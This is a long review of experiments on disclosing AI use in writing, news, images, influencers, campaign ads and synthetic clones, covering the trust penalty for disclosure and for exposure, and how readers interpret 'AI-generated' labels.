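People who learned late that AI had been used rated the agency's trustworthiness 0.50 points lower on a seven-point scale than people who had known from the start, and thought it less transparent. Early disclosure made the posts themselves seem less credible, by 0.18 points. Disclosures that said "edited" did no better than those that said "generated", and if anything did slightly worse, so an author who used AI only to tidy a draft can't count on the word "edited" to convey that.

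Early disclosure also reduced how much people learned. Long and colleagues report a 17% loss, but this appears to be a fall in the odds of a correct answer. Participants answered about 79% of questions correctly, so the loss would be about three percentage points, which is less alarming but still unwelcome in a health campaign.

The late notice harshly accused the agency of deliberately concealing its practice, and people read it immediately after trusting the posts. A quiet correction months later might do less damage. But the posts were of professional quality and covered uncontroversial topics, so a scandal about a vaccine campaign could do more damage.

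### Suspicion without a disclosure

Readers can distrust a text even when nobody has disclosed or exposed the use of AI. In 2019 Jakesch and colleagues found that people distrusted online profiles they believed AI had written when they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI texts. They called this the Replicant effect. The distrust therefore depended on readers having to wonder which profiles were written by AI. Long and colleagues worry that, as AI text spreads, audiences may come to doubt anything that hasn't been positively identified as human.

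Their own results show little sign of that. People who saw no mention of AI rated the CDC's posts about as highly as people who saw an explicit denial, and the researchers found that participants hadn't suspected AI. Zhu and Molnar's email study, described earlier, had a similar result. In both studies, senders benefited from giving no notice.

A suspicion of AI use influences readers' judgement whether or not it is right. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed research abstracts to 69 readers with relevant expertise. The readers couldn't reliably tell which abstracts a language model had written, but their guesses affected how clear and credible they found the abstracts. They gave the best ratings to human-written abstracts that a model had edited.

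Dibia examined 863 Amazon reviews of one to three stars for 78 bestselling books, collected in February and March 2026. He used a language model to score whether each reviewer suspected AI authorship, and tested the scores with a second model and a blind hand check. Thirty-eight reviews (4.4%) expressed suspicion. The share was 35.1% for books about generative AI, but that is 13 suspicious reviews of only three titles. Gardening books had the next highest share, 5.7%. The sample contains only critical reviews, mostly ones that other customers had voted helpful, so the figures can't show how many readers in general are suspicious.

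Some reviewers gave solid evidence, describing photographs that showed the wrong plants, strange features in a colouring book's pictures, and authors who didn't seem to exist. The last complaint is more about accountability than drafting, because a buyer who gets bad advice on herbs has nobody to blame. One reviewer thought a handbook by a famous gardener "doesn't read like her at all", an objection people have long made to ghostwriting. Others gave no evidence, and two accused books published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. These reviewers seem to use "AI-generated" to mean dull.

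Dibia did not find that suspicion of AI use hurt sales. Suspected books had a median rank of 5.5 on their bestseller lists, against 7.0 for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But he took all the books from bestseller lists, so his sample would miss any that suspicion had kept off them.

### When silence costs more trust than disclosure

Suppose an author cares only about keeping trust. If disclosure lowers trust by *d* points, exposure lowers it by *e* points, and the chance of exposure is *p*, an author who stays silent loses *p* × *e* points on average. Silence is therefore the worse choice when *p* is greater than the break-even chance, *d* ÷ *e*.

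Schilke and Reimann found that people lose more trust when their AI use is exposed than when they disclose it. This shows only that disclosing preserves more trust on average once the chance of exposure passes some threshold below 100%. If disclosure reduced a client's trust in a designer by 20% and exposure reduced it by 25%, the threshold would be 80%. If exposure reduced it by 40%, the threshold would be 50%.

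Long and colleagues report that disclosure lowered trust in the CDC by 0.18 points, but they also conclude that early disclosure didn't affect it. Both can be true if 0.18 is the average across all three groups that learned of AI use, including the one that learned late. On that reading, if the groups were equal in size, early disclosure lowered trust by only about 0.01 points and late revelation by about 0.51.

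| Reading of the 0.18 | Cost of disclosure (*d*) | Cost of exposure (*e*) | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of early and late groups | 0.01 | 0.51 | About 3% |
| Early disclosure alone | 0.18 | 0.68 | About 26% |

The lower figure fits the researchers' conclusion better. They found no effect of early disclosure on trust in the CDC, so the true break-even chance could be zero. In that case, almost any risk of exposure makes silence the worse choice for an organisation's reputation.

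The risk of exposure also grows with each undisclosed article. If each one has a 1% chance of being exposed, a columnist's chance of at least one exposure is about 3% after three articles and more than 26% after thirty-one. This assumes that the chances are independent, that regular disclosure reduces trust only once, and that readers punish an exposure equally whenever it happens. The risk is greatest for newspaper contributors, because anyone can run their published work through a detector years later. Detectors will also occasionally flag writers who didn't use AI.

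The result changes if the author cares more about the message than about reputation. Participants in the CDC study rated the posts and answered the questions before the late notice appeared, so the agency that stayed silent kept its credibility on melanoma, though it lost trust afterwards. Long and colleagues accept that silence is the most effective short-term strategy if there is no danger of detection, but call it ethically questionable.

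### Why the calculation doesn't settle the duty

The calculation includes only the author's losses. A larger disclosure penalty raises the break-even chance of exposure and so makes silence more attractive, but the penalty is often large because the audience cares who wrote the message. Nakano and colleagues found the greatest losses in personal letters, which are also unlikely to be exposed because people rarely run a friend's letter through a detector. A self-interested author would therefore have the strongest reason to stay silent with a reader like Roxane, who relies on the words as evidence of what the man she loves is like.

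A company may also have reason to disclose AI use when it owes nobody disclosure. For example, a manufacturer whose engineer has tested every step of an AI-drafted boiler manual might mention the AI because it fears a hostile news story. That may be sensible public relations, but customers were relying on the engineer's testing, which they had without the notice.

The calculation also leaves out the harm to other writers. Each time someone is caught hiding AI use, readers have another reason to suspect the next text, and that suspicion may fall on writers who have nothing to disclose. Reviewers have accused books from 2018 and 2019 of being written with AI, though ChatGPT did not exist when they were published.

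Authors who fear losing trust by disclosing AI use can also write the message without AI. Long and colleagues suggest this for health agencies unless the gains in efficiency or quality make up for the loss of credibility. It would be a burden for someone writing hundreds of routine notices, but an apology or a letter to a friend in hospital takes perhaps half an hour.

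## Experiments on labelled news, science and political text

People who disclose that they used AI may lose some trust, but labelling the text might still help readers decide what to believe. Supporters of labels often hope that readers will check a post more carefully if they know AI produced it.

If labels help readers tell true from false, they should lower belief in false items and leave belief in true ones unchanged. A label that lowers belief in both by the same amount makes readers more sceptical but no better at judging. To distinguish these effects, researchers have to show people both true and false texts, with and without the label, and only some have done so.

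### True and false items under the same label

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed nearly 2,000 Americans 16 headlines laid out like Facebook posts. Half were true and came from mainstream news outlets, and half were false and came from fact-checking sites. Each participant saw eight headlines rewritten by ChatGPT and the other eight in their original form. Half of the participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and the rest rated how likely they were to share them.

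The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered the ratings of ChatGPT's headlines by 0.17 points on a six-point scale, and by about as much for true headlines as for false ones. Headlines written by people lost a similar amount when the researchers gave them the same label, so participants were reacting to the label itself. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals, which means the label roughly cancelled the gain from rewriting.

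Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found a more worrying pattern among 433 people in China. Each participant rated the credibility of eight posts in the style of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X. GPT-4 wrote four accurate posts from articles on an official site that debunks rumours, and four that repeated the rumours as fact. The posts were about cancer risks in food, washing food, heart health and eye disease. Software randomly chose which posts carried a red line of text at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

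Without the label, participants rated the true posts about 0.84 points above the false ones on a five-point scale. The label lowered the true posts by 0.21 points and raised the false ones by about 0.71. The false posts were then rated 0.09 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant, so participants could no longer tell the true posts from the false ones.

The label lowered the credibility ratings of true posts more among participants with a more negative attitude to AI. These participants were also more resistant to the false posts about food, but the label still raised their ratings of those posts by 0.69 points.

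Lin and Zhang suggest that many people think of machines as objective, which would make a rumour seem more neutral if a machine wrote it and a careful explanation seem worse without a human expert behind it. They didn't measure whether participants thought the posts objective, so this explanation remains a guess. They also point out that Chinese audiences are more favourable to AI than Western ones. The label's wording may have contributed too, because "was detected" could suggest that somebody had inspected the post and found nothing worse to report.

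The experiment is worth replicating. It used only eight posts, and more than 85% of the participants had a degree. The researchers also picked false posts that people in a pretest found unconvincing, which left plenty of room for the posts' credibility to rise. In the American experiment, the label made false headlines less believable, the opposite of what happened in China. The label did not make readers better at separating true from false in either country.

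### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

Altay and Gilardi ran another experiment with about 3,000 Americans and Britons to find out why the label lowers belief. They gave some participants a definition of "AI-generated" before showing them ten headlines, and gave others the label without a definition. The table compares each group with people who saw no labels.

| What the researchers said "AI-generated" meant | Change in ratings of labelled headlines, on a six-point scale |
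|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.10 |
| A journalist chose the topic and wrote the article, and AI improved its clarity and style | No detectable change |
| A journalist chose the topic and supplied sources, and AI wrote a first draft | No detectable change |
| AI chose the topic and wrote the whole article | −0.08 |

People who got no definition of the label reacted much like those who believed AI had done everything. When asked directly what the label meant, they agreed most strongly that AI had written the whole article. The label had no measurable negative effect once people knew that a journalist had chosen the subject and supplied the sources.

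An "AI-generated" label can mislead readers when a person decides what a text says and has AI word it. If a newspaper printed that label under a column that AI had only condensed, many readers would conclude that the columnist had contributed nothing. The label would be defensible as a description of what the software did, but it would give those readers a false belief.

Readers still want publishers to label AI use. Participants in the same experiment supported labels most strongly when AI had written the whole article, averaging 5.8 out of 7, but they also supported them for most lesser uses, at about 5.1. They want a notice for light editing, but will probably misread one that is too short.

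The researchers gave participants the definitions twice and quizzed them in between, which no newspaper could do with its readers. A practical notice would state what the reporter and the AI each did, for example "Our reporter chose the subject and supplied the sources, and AI wrote the first draft."

### Ratings of accuracy and changes of opinion

Most of these experiments rely on volunteers from online survey sites, who tend to know more about AI than the average person. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, instead used a probability sample, drawn at random from a list covering nearly the whole population. In mid-2024, 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work, on a page designed to look like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI"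 icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

The label lowered ratings of the article's accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, which is 4% of the range. It also slightly reduced interest in learning more about basic income. It had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on how much people worried about misinformation in online news.

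Some participants read a version of the article that only praised basic income, and others read one that included drawbacks such as inflation. The label lowered the perceived accuracy of both versions by about the same amount. If it had made people read more critically, it should have lowered the perceived accuracy of the one-sided version more.

Wang and colleagues also gave half of the participants a short explanation beforehand of what generative AI is and how news organisations use it. They expected this to make the label more damaging, but their estimates imply that the label lowered the article's score by only about 0.08 points among people who had read the explanation, compared with about 0.24 among those who hadn't. More than half of the people they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. Part of the drop may therefore have come from surprise, and the drop may have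 shrunk since 2024 as people got used to chatbots.

Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford measured changes of opinion more directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans for their views on one of four policy proposals, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after reading a message in favour of it. They chose little-debated proposals so that opinions could still move. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had generated the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

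The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. People who saw the AI label moved 0.1 points more than people who saw no label and 1.0 point less than those who thought a human expert had written the message, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Participants did notice the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it. The labels also didn't change ratings of accuracy or willingness to share. Given the margin of error, the AI label could still have reduced the messages' effect by up to 1.7 points, or nearly a fifth. Older participants were about 3 points less persuaded when they thought the author was AI than when they thought it was a human expert.

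An author who has AI draft an honest policy argument therefore seems to lose little by labelling it. The same result suggests that labels may do little to protect the public from propaganda. However, the messages in this experiment were accurate and full of evidence, and Gallegos and colleagues suspect that a label would weaken emotional or personal appeals more.

The American accuracy result conflicts with the British one, probably for at least two reasons. The American participants came from Prolific, whose users are fairly used to AI text, whereas many of the British participants had barely heard of such text. "Expert AI model" is also a more flattering description than "ChatGPT". Neither experiment found that the label changed how much people supported a policy.

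Other researchers have found that AI labels weaken arguments, but often by asking people how persuasive an argument is rather than measuring whether it changes their opinions. The survey article *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label said AI had written them than when it said a person had, especially an expert. People can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their minds after reading it. In another experiment in the survey, participants thought the source less competent when they learned it was AI, but they rated its advice just as highly and were equally willing to use it.

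*The Effects of Perceived AI Use On Content Perceptions* (2024) reports a similar split for news, travel, health information and jokes, all written by people. Participants thought less of the creator when they believed AI was involved, but their judgement of the content didn't change. The disclosure penalty that Schilke and Reimann measured is also a judgement of people, so it may not carry over to what they write.

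### Short notices and detailed ones

A longer notice could correct the impression that no human was involved, but the evidence on how readers respond to the extra detail is mixed. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a small study by Pooja Prajod and colleagues, found that only detailed notices lowered trust. Participants read twelve short articles attributed to invented news outlets. In the first of three sessions, the articles had no notice. In the other two, one group saw one-line notices and the other saw detailed ones. The researchers recruited 40 people but excluded six who said they had missed or not read a notice, despite instructions to read it.

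For lightly edited articles, the short notice stated only that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process". The detailed notice listed what the tool had helped with, including structure, language and suggestions for fact-checking. It also stated that a journalist had reviewed and approved everything, and gave an address for reporting errors.

Trust in political articles was almost the same with a short notice, a detailed notice or no notice. Trust in lifestyle articles fell from 9.9 to 9.2, on a scale that runs to 15, with the detailed notice but not with the short one. The researchers also recorded whether participants spent a token to see the source behind an article, and whether they said at the end of each session that they would subscribe to the outlet.

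| | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles whose source participants checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Sessions after which they would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Supporters of labels hope readers will check sources, so the rise is encouraging. But everyone read the articles without notices first, so some of the later checking may have come from practice with the tokens. In interviews, more participants mentioned interest in the topic than trust as a reason for checking. Participants saw only the source's headline and outlet, so the experiment can't show that checking improved their judgement. The subscriptions were hypothetical, and the fall in them was clearly significant only when a detailed notice described heavy use of AI.

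Twenty-two of the 34 participants nevertheless preferred the detailed notice. This preference can be consistent with their lower trust, because people can value information that makes them trust something less. Readers of the detailed notice learned that AI had a part in the article's structure and fact-checking, whereas the short notice's mention of "an extra layer" of editing gave readers almost no information. Some of the lost trust may be a reasonable response to learning more.

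Detail had a better effect in a much larger experiment by Trusting News, an organisation that helps newsrooms earn trust, and Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota. According to Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, they showed 3,995 Americans a story from an invented news organisation. Some saw a label disclosing only that AI was used, and others saw longer labels that added how the newsroom had used it, that a person had reviewed the result, and why the newsroom had chosen to use AI. Confidence in the organisation rose with each addition, but it was still highest among people who saw no label or a label stating that no AI was used.

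In both studies, people who read a full account of AI use trusted the news less than people who read nothing about AI. Their results differ on whether a bare label does better or worse than a full account. The larger experiment deserves more weight on that question, but its bare label stated flatly that AI was used, while Prajod's one-line notice for light editing was so vague that it may not have worried anyone.

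*See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested labels on news posts with AI-made pictures among 60 Chinese high-school students. Both a simple label and a longer one with technical details and cautionary advice made the students less willing to share the posts, and the longer label had the larger effect.

Trusting News also worked with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland that put notices on real stories and invited readers to a survey. Of the respondents, 42% were less likely to trust the story after seeing the notice and 30% were more likely to. These readers chose to respond, and 30% of them thought news organisations should never use AI, so they were probably more hostile to AI than the average reader. Still, 47% felt positive about the information in the notice and 32% felt negative. Many seem to have welcomed being told about the AI but disliked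 that it was used.

Readers also have to see the notice. Trusting News and Toff tested its position with another 2,008 people and real stories from Swiss Info and USA Today. More than 80% noticed a notice beside or below the article, but only 44% noticed one that appeared when they moved the cursor over a label. In Prajod's study, eight of the eleven people who preferred a one-line notice wanted to be able to open a fuller version. If a newspaper offers that, the visible line has to contain the essential fact, such as that AI wrote the first draft, because most readers may never open the rest.

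### What readers infer when there is no label

Labels can also change how people read unlabelled items. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in those headlines, but the participants who saw them believed the other headlines, both true and false, more than a control group did.

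Readers can make this mistake through sound reasoning. Suppose that half of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers flag 40% of the false ones, without errors. Then 20 headlines carry warnings and 80 don't, and 50 of those 80 are true. A headline without a warning now has a 62.5% chance of being true, compared with 50% before. Readers are right to believe such headlines a little more on average, but this also leads them to believe the 30 false ones more.

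Marking true headlines as well as false ones removes the ambiguity of a missing mark. If half of 100 headlines are true, and fact-checkers mark 40% of the true ones as true and 40% of the false ones as false, half of the 60 unmarked headlines are true, so a missing mark gives readers no evidence either way. When Pennycook and colleagues added "TRUE" tags in an experiment with 1,568 people, warnings on false headlines no longer made people more willing to share unmarked ones, and even made them slightly less willing.

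A related worry is that AI labels will lead readers to assume that anything unlabelled is human-made or reliable. Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments, even when half of the AI-written headlines had no label. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found a small effect for pictures. The results may differ because people already assume a person wrote a headline, so labels on other headlines add little to that belief. But only 39% of the Americans who saw political messages with no named author thought a person had written them.

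The effect could grow as labels become common. The AI Act's exemption for reviewed text makes it especially unsafe to infer that a person wrote an unlabelled article, because AI may have written all of it. *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a study of how to show AI's share in a news story, cites research in which readers wanted to know a text's origin despite that exemption.

Newspapers could copy the "TRUE" tags by also marking articles written without AI, as one participant in Prajod's study suggested. In the Trusting News experiment, confidence was about as high with a "no AI" label as with no label, so a newspaper wouldn't lose anything by using it. But the label is useful only if it is accurate, and editors often can't tell whether a contributor used AI.

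### Labelling the process and labelling the claim

Researchers distinguish labels that describe how something was made from labels that warn it may mislead (*Unspectacular Feed*, 2026). "AI-generated" describes a process, so readers who treat it as a warning will misjudge every accurate text that carries it. In Altay and Gilardi's first experiment, labelling false headlines "false" lowered their ratings by about 9% of the scale, while labelling headlines as AI-generated lowered ratings by less than 3%. The "false" label did not affect the ratings of true headlines.

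AI labels take less work than labels that call a claim false, because a platform can apply them without reading the post or checking its claims. For the same reason, they contain no information about whether the post is right. A label on text can correct a reader's belief about who or what chose the words, which matters for an essay on grief or a columnist's distinctive style, but it is little help to someone deciding whether to wash chicken before cooking it.

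Lin and Zhang propose adding a sentence to the AI label warning that nobody has independently verified the information. They haven't tested this warning, and it would be false for an article that a specialist had checked. In that case the author could instead name the specialist and the studies they consulted, so that doubtful readers can look them up. Trusting News found that learning about the AI use affected people more than any reassurance that followed, so the author shouldn't expect the extra sentence to win back all the trust.

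## Experiments on labelled faces, voices and images

A label on a synthetic face or voice can correct a more basic belief than a label on a text can, namely that somebody was there to film or record. People also seem to want labels more on faces and voices. The research company MediaScience asked consumers when advertisers should disclose AI. According to ContentGrip's *AI disclosure labels show no downside in ad metrics, MediaScience study finds*, 60% wanted disclosure when AI simulates human beings, 45% when it supplies voices and 33% when it writes the script.

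Much of the research on labelled appearances comes from advertising, where researchers can count clicks as well as ask people whom they trust.

### Invented influencers

*Disclosing the virtual nature of virtual influencers* (2025) reports two online experiments, with 245 and 429 participants, on American women aged 18 to 34 who used Instagram. The first compared a human influencer with a virtual one whose artificial nature was disclosed either prominently or subtly. Overall, participants found the prominently disclosed virtual influencer less credible than both the subtly disclosed one and the human. Comparisons between the subtly disclosed influencer and the human gave mixed results. Lower credibility was associated with a poorer opinion of the brand and less intention to buy. The researchers also expected virtual influencers to do better when promoting digital products, but the type of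 product made no difference.

These experiments suggest that subtle disclosures harm advertising less than prominent ones, perhaps partly because fewer people notice them. The first experiment had no group that saw the virtual influencer without a disclosure, so it can't show how much the subtle disclosure informed viewers. A faint notice would also fail to meet New York's requirement that the notice be conspicuous.

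*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers. More humanlike virtual influencers got more engagement. Disclosing that they were AI reduced clicks on links and the number of people who watched at least three seconds of video, and the reductions were largest for the highly realistic influencers. That difference makes sense if the disclosure corrected a mistake, because hardly anyone takes a cartoon for a person. Some of the clicks that the realistic influencers lost had probably come from viewers who thought they were real people.

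Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* reports that even when people knew an influencer was AI-generated, their response depended on whether they liked her, trusted her or felt that she understood them. Fans of the AI streamer Neuro-sama respond in much the same way.

Disclosure can also change what people think of the product. In June 2026 Ripinka Koli Patil and Dan Hamilton Rice published an analysis of eight studies using data from Meta and from experiments. According to MediaCat's *AI disclosure*, people who saw that an advertisement used AI thought the advertiser had made little effort and assumed the product was poor too. The share of people who clicked fell by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was stronger for handmade products and weaker when the advertisement emphasised the efficiency of machines. Carney and colleagues had found a similar reaction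 to perceived effort on TikTok.

The reaction to handmade goods has some basis, because someone buying a hand-thrown bowl is paying for a potter's work, and a generated picture may not show the bowl she will receive. It is harder to justify thinking less of an accountant because a synthetic presenter read out the office's opening hours.

MediaScience, by contrast, found that labels did not harm its advertising measures, but a label naturally does less harm when half the audience misses it. Only 38% of viewers were aware of the AI use after seeing an icon, compared with 49% when text stayed on the screen. Consumers preferred icons to the other styles by 13 points, although the fewest viewers were aware of the AI use after seeing one.

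### Separating the label from the face

A person who sees a labelled generated face may react to the face, the label or both, and many experiments can't separate these effects. If researchers show generated faces and photographs without labels, they don't control which ones people believe are real. If they put different labels on the same photographs, they can measure the effect of belief but not the effect of synthetic faces. Eiserbeck and colleagues used the second method in 2023 and found that smiles lost most of their usual emotional effect when viewers believed AI had made the faces, while angry faces kept theirs.

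In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people generated faces and photographs of real people, each with the label "Made with AI", the label "Made by a human" or no label. Two of the six combinations carried a false label. This design let the researchers separate the effect of a face's actual source from the effect of its label. Participants looked at each face for four seconds while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity and a camera tracked their eyes.

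Brain responses to generated and real faces were almost identical. Labelled faces produced a slightly larger response between 200 and 350 milliseconds after they appeared, when people register something notable or unexpected. Falsely labelled faces produced a slightly larger response between 300 and 500 milliseconds, which psychologists associate with revising a first impression. A later response linked to emotion didn't change. Participants also looked at labelled faces more often but more briefly each time, and didn't look at them for longer overall.

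The two brain effects are small, and the margin of error for each includes zero. The eye-movement results are clearer, but some of the extra glances may have come from people reading the label. The researchers counted glances anywhere on the picture, including the bottom right corner, where the label sat.

The faces Mitrevska and colleagues used probably gave viewers clues about which labels were false. The researchers kept only the 82 of 320 generated faces that 169 online raters consistently judged to be AI-made. The photographs came from another collection, with white backgrounds and grey clothing, while the generated pictures had pastel backgrounds and smoothed skin. The researchers conclude that viewers couldn't reliably reject a false label because the face gave them no clue, but that is hard to reconcile with viewers' stronger response to false labels, since they could only notice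 a mismatch if something about the face suggested one. We can therefore learn little from the study about avatars good enough to fool people, and it didn't measure trust. The design would be valuable with more convincing faces and a question about trust.

In *The Cost of Transparency*, Kerim, Murphy and colleagues (2026) took biometric measurements and found that labels drew viewers' early glances away from the persuasive part of an advertisement. Labels that implied more automation reduced perceived authenticity more. Showing the label before the advertisement strengthened these effects. This is awkward for companies in the EU, which must label a deep fake by the time someone first sees it.

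### Photographs that readers take for AI

People also suspect that pictures made without AI are AI-generated. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. Some saw a news agency's photograph, with or without its credit. Others saw a close copy made with the image generator DALL·E, with or without a label. Readers chose whether to receive the site's weekly newsletter before answering whether they thought the image was AI-generated.

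| What readers saw | Said the image was AI-generated | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI copy, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI copy, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

The differences in newsletter requests were too small to distinguish from chance. Readers' beliefs about the image mattered more. Those who thought it was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to ask for the newsletter than those who thought it was real, even when they had seen the genuine photograph. They also rated the site as less accurate and less trustworthy.

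The 47.2% figure should be read with caution because readers had to answer yes or no, so many were probably guessing, and the question itself may have made them suspicious. The label still did not help much. Nearly half of the people who saw a caption saying DALL·E had made the picture later answered that it was not AI-generated, although readers spent an average of more than 90 seconds on the page.

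Adena and colleagues conclude that belief drives demand, but they didn't assign beliefs at random. Readers who already disliked the article or distrusted the site may have been more likely to call its picture fake. The researchers did assign the labels at random, so comparing the labelled groups gives better evidence of cause and effect. Readers who saw the labelled AI picture rated the site lower than readers who saw the credited photograph, but they asked for the newsletter about as often. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the site lost reputation than that it lost subscribers.

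After seeing the caption, one reader wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated". Altay and Gilardi found that people make the same kind of inference about headlines. A writer who illustrates her own reporting with a generated image could avoid this inference by also stating in the caption who wrote the article.

A label on a picture can also distort how people judge the claim beside it. *Unspectacular Feed* cites a 2026 experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But participants also became more receptive to false claims with human-made pictures, similar to the implied-truth effect, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled AI pictures.

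Giving the reason for using AI helps somewhat. In research by Li and Lu that the same paper describes, people reacted better to generated news images when told that the images protected somebody's privacy than when told that they saved money or given only a plain disclaimer. They still trusted the news organisation less than when it used photographs. An editor who shows an invented face in place of a frightened witness therefore has a good reason to explain why.

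### Disclaimers on campaign advertisements

By April 2026, 31 American states had laws about deepfakes in political communications, many of which exempt material that carries a disclosure, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) tested the effect of such a disclosure on an advertisement for a fictional mayoral candidate. It made two versions from the same script, one without AI and one with the candidate's voice and facial expressions generated by AI. Different viewers saw each version with or without the sentence "This ad has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence".

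Viewers recorded their reactions as they watched, and approval fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* reports that the disclaimer increased mistrust even of the advertisement made without AI. Viewers became more attentive and more critical after seeing it. Large type measurably reduced trust, while many people missed the disclaimer in small type. Viewers more familiar with AI reacted less.

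The AAPC has a stake in this result. Its members make campaign advertisements, increasingly with AI, and its director of advocacy presented the study as a warning to lawmakers who require disclaimers. Campaigns & Elections doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the fall. The finding is still believable, because headlines written by people also lost credibility when Altay and Gilardi labelled them as AI-generated.

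This result is weaker as an argument against disclosure, because a law that requires a notice only when AI has changed a candidate's face or voice wouldn't put one on the unaltered advertisement. The wording is a more serious problem. Like the bare "AI-generated" label, it could describe either a forgery or a clone the candidate approved. A notice that the candidate approved the message and that AI generated his voice would distinguish the two.

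Few consultants think it ethical to make a whole campaign advertisement with AI and not disclose it. FiftyPlusOne reports that 20% of Republican consultants, 11% of Democratic ones and 6% of nonpartisan ones thought so, compared with 68%, 56% and 41% when the use of AI was disclosed.

In experiments that PsyPost describes, people correctly suspected that videos of the American politician Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Buma were deepfakes, but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Opinions fell most among their supporters. A notice may therefore do little to protect the victim of a dishonest candidate, though it may somewhat reduce trust in an honest one.

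### Crediting the part that AI changed

A single AI label doesn't distinguish a retouched photograph from an invented scene. *Unspectacular Feed*, published in November 2026, describes a prototype social network with more detailed disclosure. People who post a picture can name the AI technique and its purpose, attach the original, and outline the areas that AI altered. The network can then blur those areas and overlay the explanation. It also runs a detector and records on each person's profile how often they have disclosed AI use.

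Fifteen viewers assessed nine posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran, some with real pictures and some with altered or generated ones. They often approved of a disclosure without believing the picture. For a generated image of a world leader, they rated their comfort with the disclosure at 3.53 out of 5 and their trust that the image was authentic at 1.73. This is a good result, because the poster had been open about an image that nobody should have taken for a photograph.

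Viewers also learned from credits that a real photograph can have altered details. One had not known this until she saw a credited photograph of graves. Another trusted that post a little less because the editing seemed unnecessary. With only an "AI" label, she could not have judged whether the editing was necessary.

These credits are weak because they depend on the people who write them. The researchers asked 15 creators to post three pictures each and told them how AI had been used in the pictures. On an entirely AI-generated image of an airstrike, six creators marked nearly the whole picture, three marked only part of it and six marked nothing. One chose "audio cleanup" for all three still images. Three attached chat logs from other tasks to another picture. None had an obvious motive to mislead. Somebody who did could disclose a small edit, such as removing a lamp post, without disclosing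 that AI had generated the whole scene, and gain a reputation for honesty.

Eight of the 15 creators thought such detailed disclosure might put people off using AI. The study shows that viewers use the extra detail, but it doesn't establish that credits work better than a plain label, because it had no group with a plain label.

### Real speakers who agree to a clone

Few experiments involve real people who have agreed to appear through a synthetic copy of themselves, although this case is the most similar to an author presenting their own ideas. In the closest one, a classroom study from October 2023, Rosa-García (2025) showed 97 first-year students in Spain a video on how demand responds to price. As *Student Reactions to AI-Replicant Professor in an Econ 101 Teaching Video* reports, an avatar copied the face, voice and gestures of the students' own professor, and ChatGPT had written the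 script. About half of the students learned from their questionnaire that AI had made the video.

All the students saw the same avatar. Those who weren't told it was synthetic rated the video 6.14 out of 7 for usefulness, and those who were told rated it 5.65, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Ten of the 48 students who were told rated the video at least two points below a written handout on the same subject, compared with four of the 49 who weren't. Several of those ten complained about things such as its "artificial appearance".

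This is weak evidence that students marked the video down for the professor's synthetic face. They may have objected to the AI-written script instead, and no group watched a recording of the real professor. When Rosa-García compared each student's rating of the video with their rating of the handout, the gap between the two groups was no longer significant overall. The informed students still found the video useful. In a course that Donald Patterson describes, students watched videos presented by an avatar of their instructor more than 17,500 times over two terms, but nobody tested the effect of a label.

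An existing relationship probably helps people accept a synthetic version of someone. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), a study of what people said about AI clones of their managers, found that workers were more comfortable with the idea if they already trusted the manager. That trust weakened once the clone took over small meetings or private conversations, and workers worried about not being able to tell the manager from the software. Audiences also seem to care whether an author approves a script or lets a clone improvise.

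In a survey by the marketing agency Billion Dollar Boy, 57% of consumers thought that digital copies of online creators, made with the creators' consent, erode trust in what creators publish. Among creators, 85% were open to having one. The agency works with creators and brands. Opinions about copies in general also don't show how a particular creator's followers would react to a clear disclosure.

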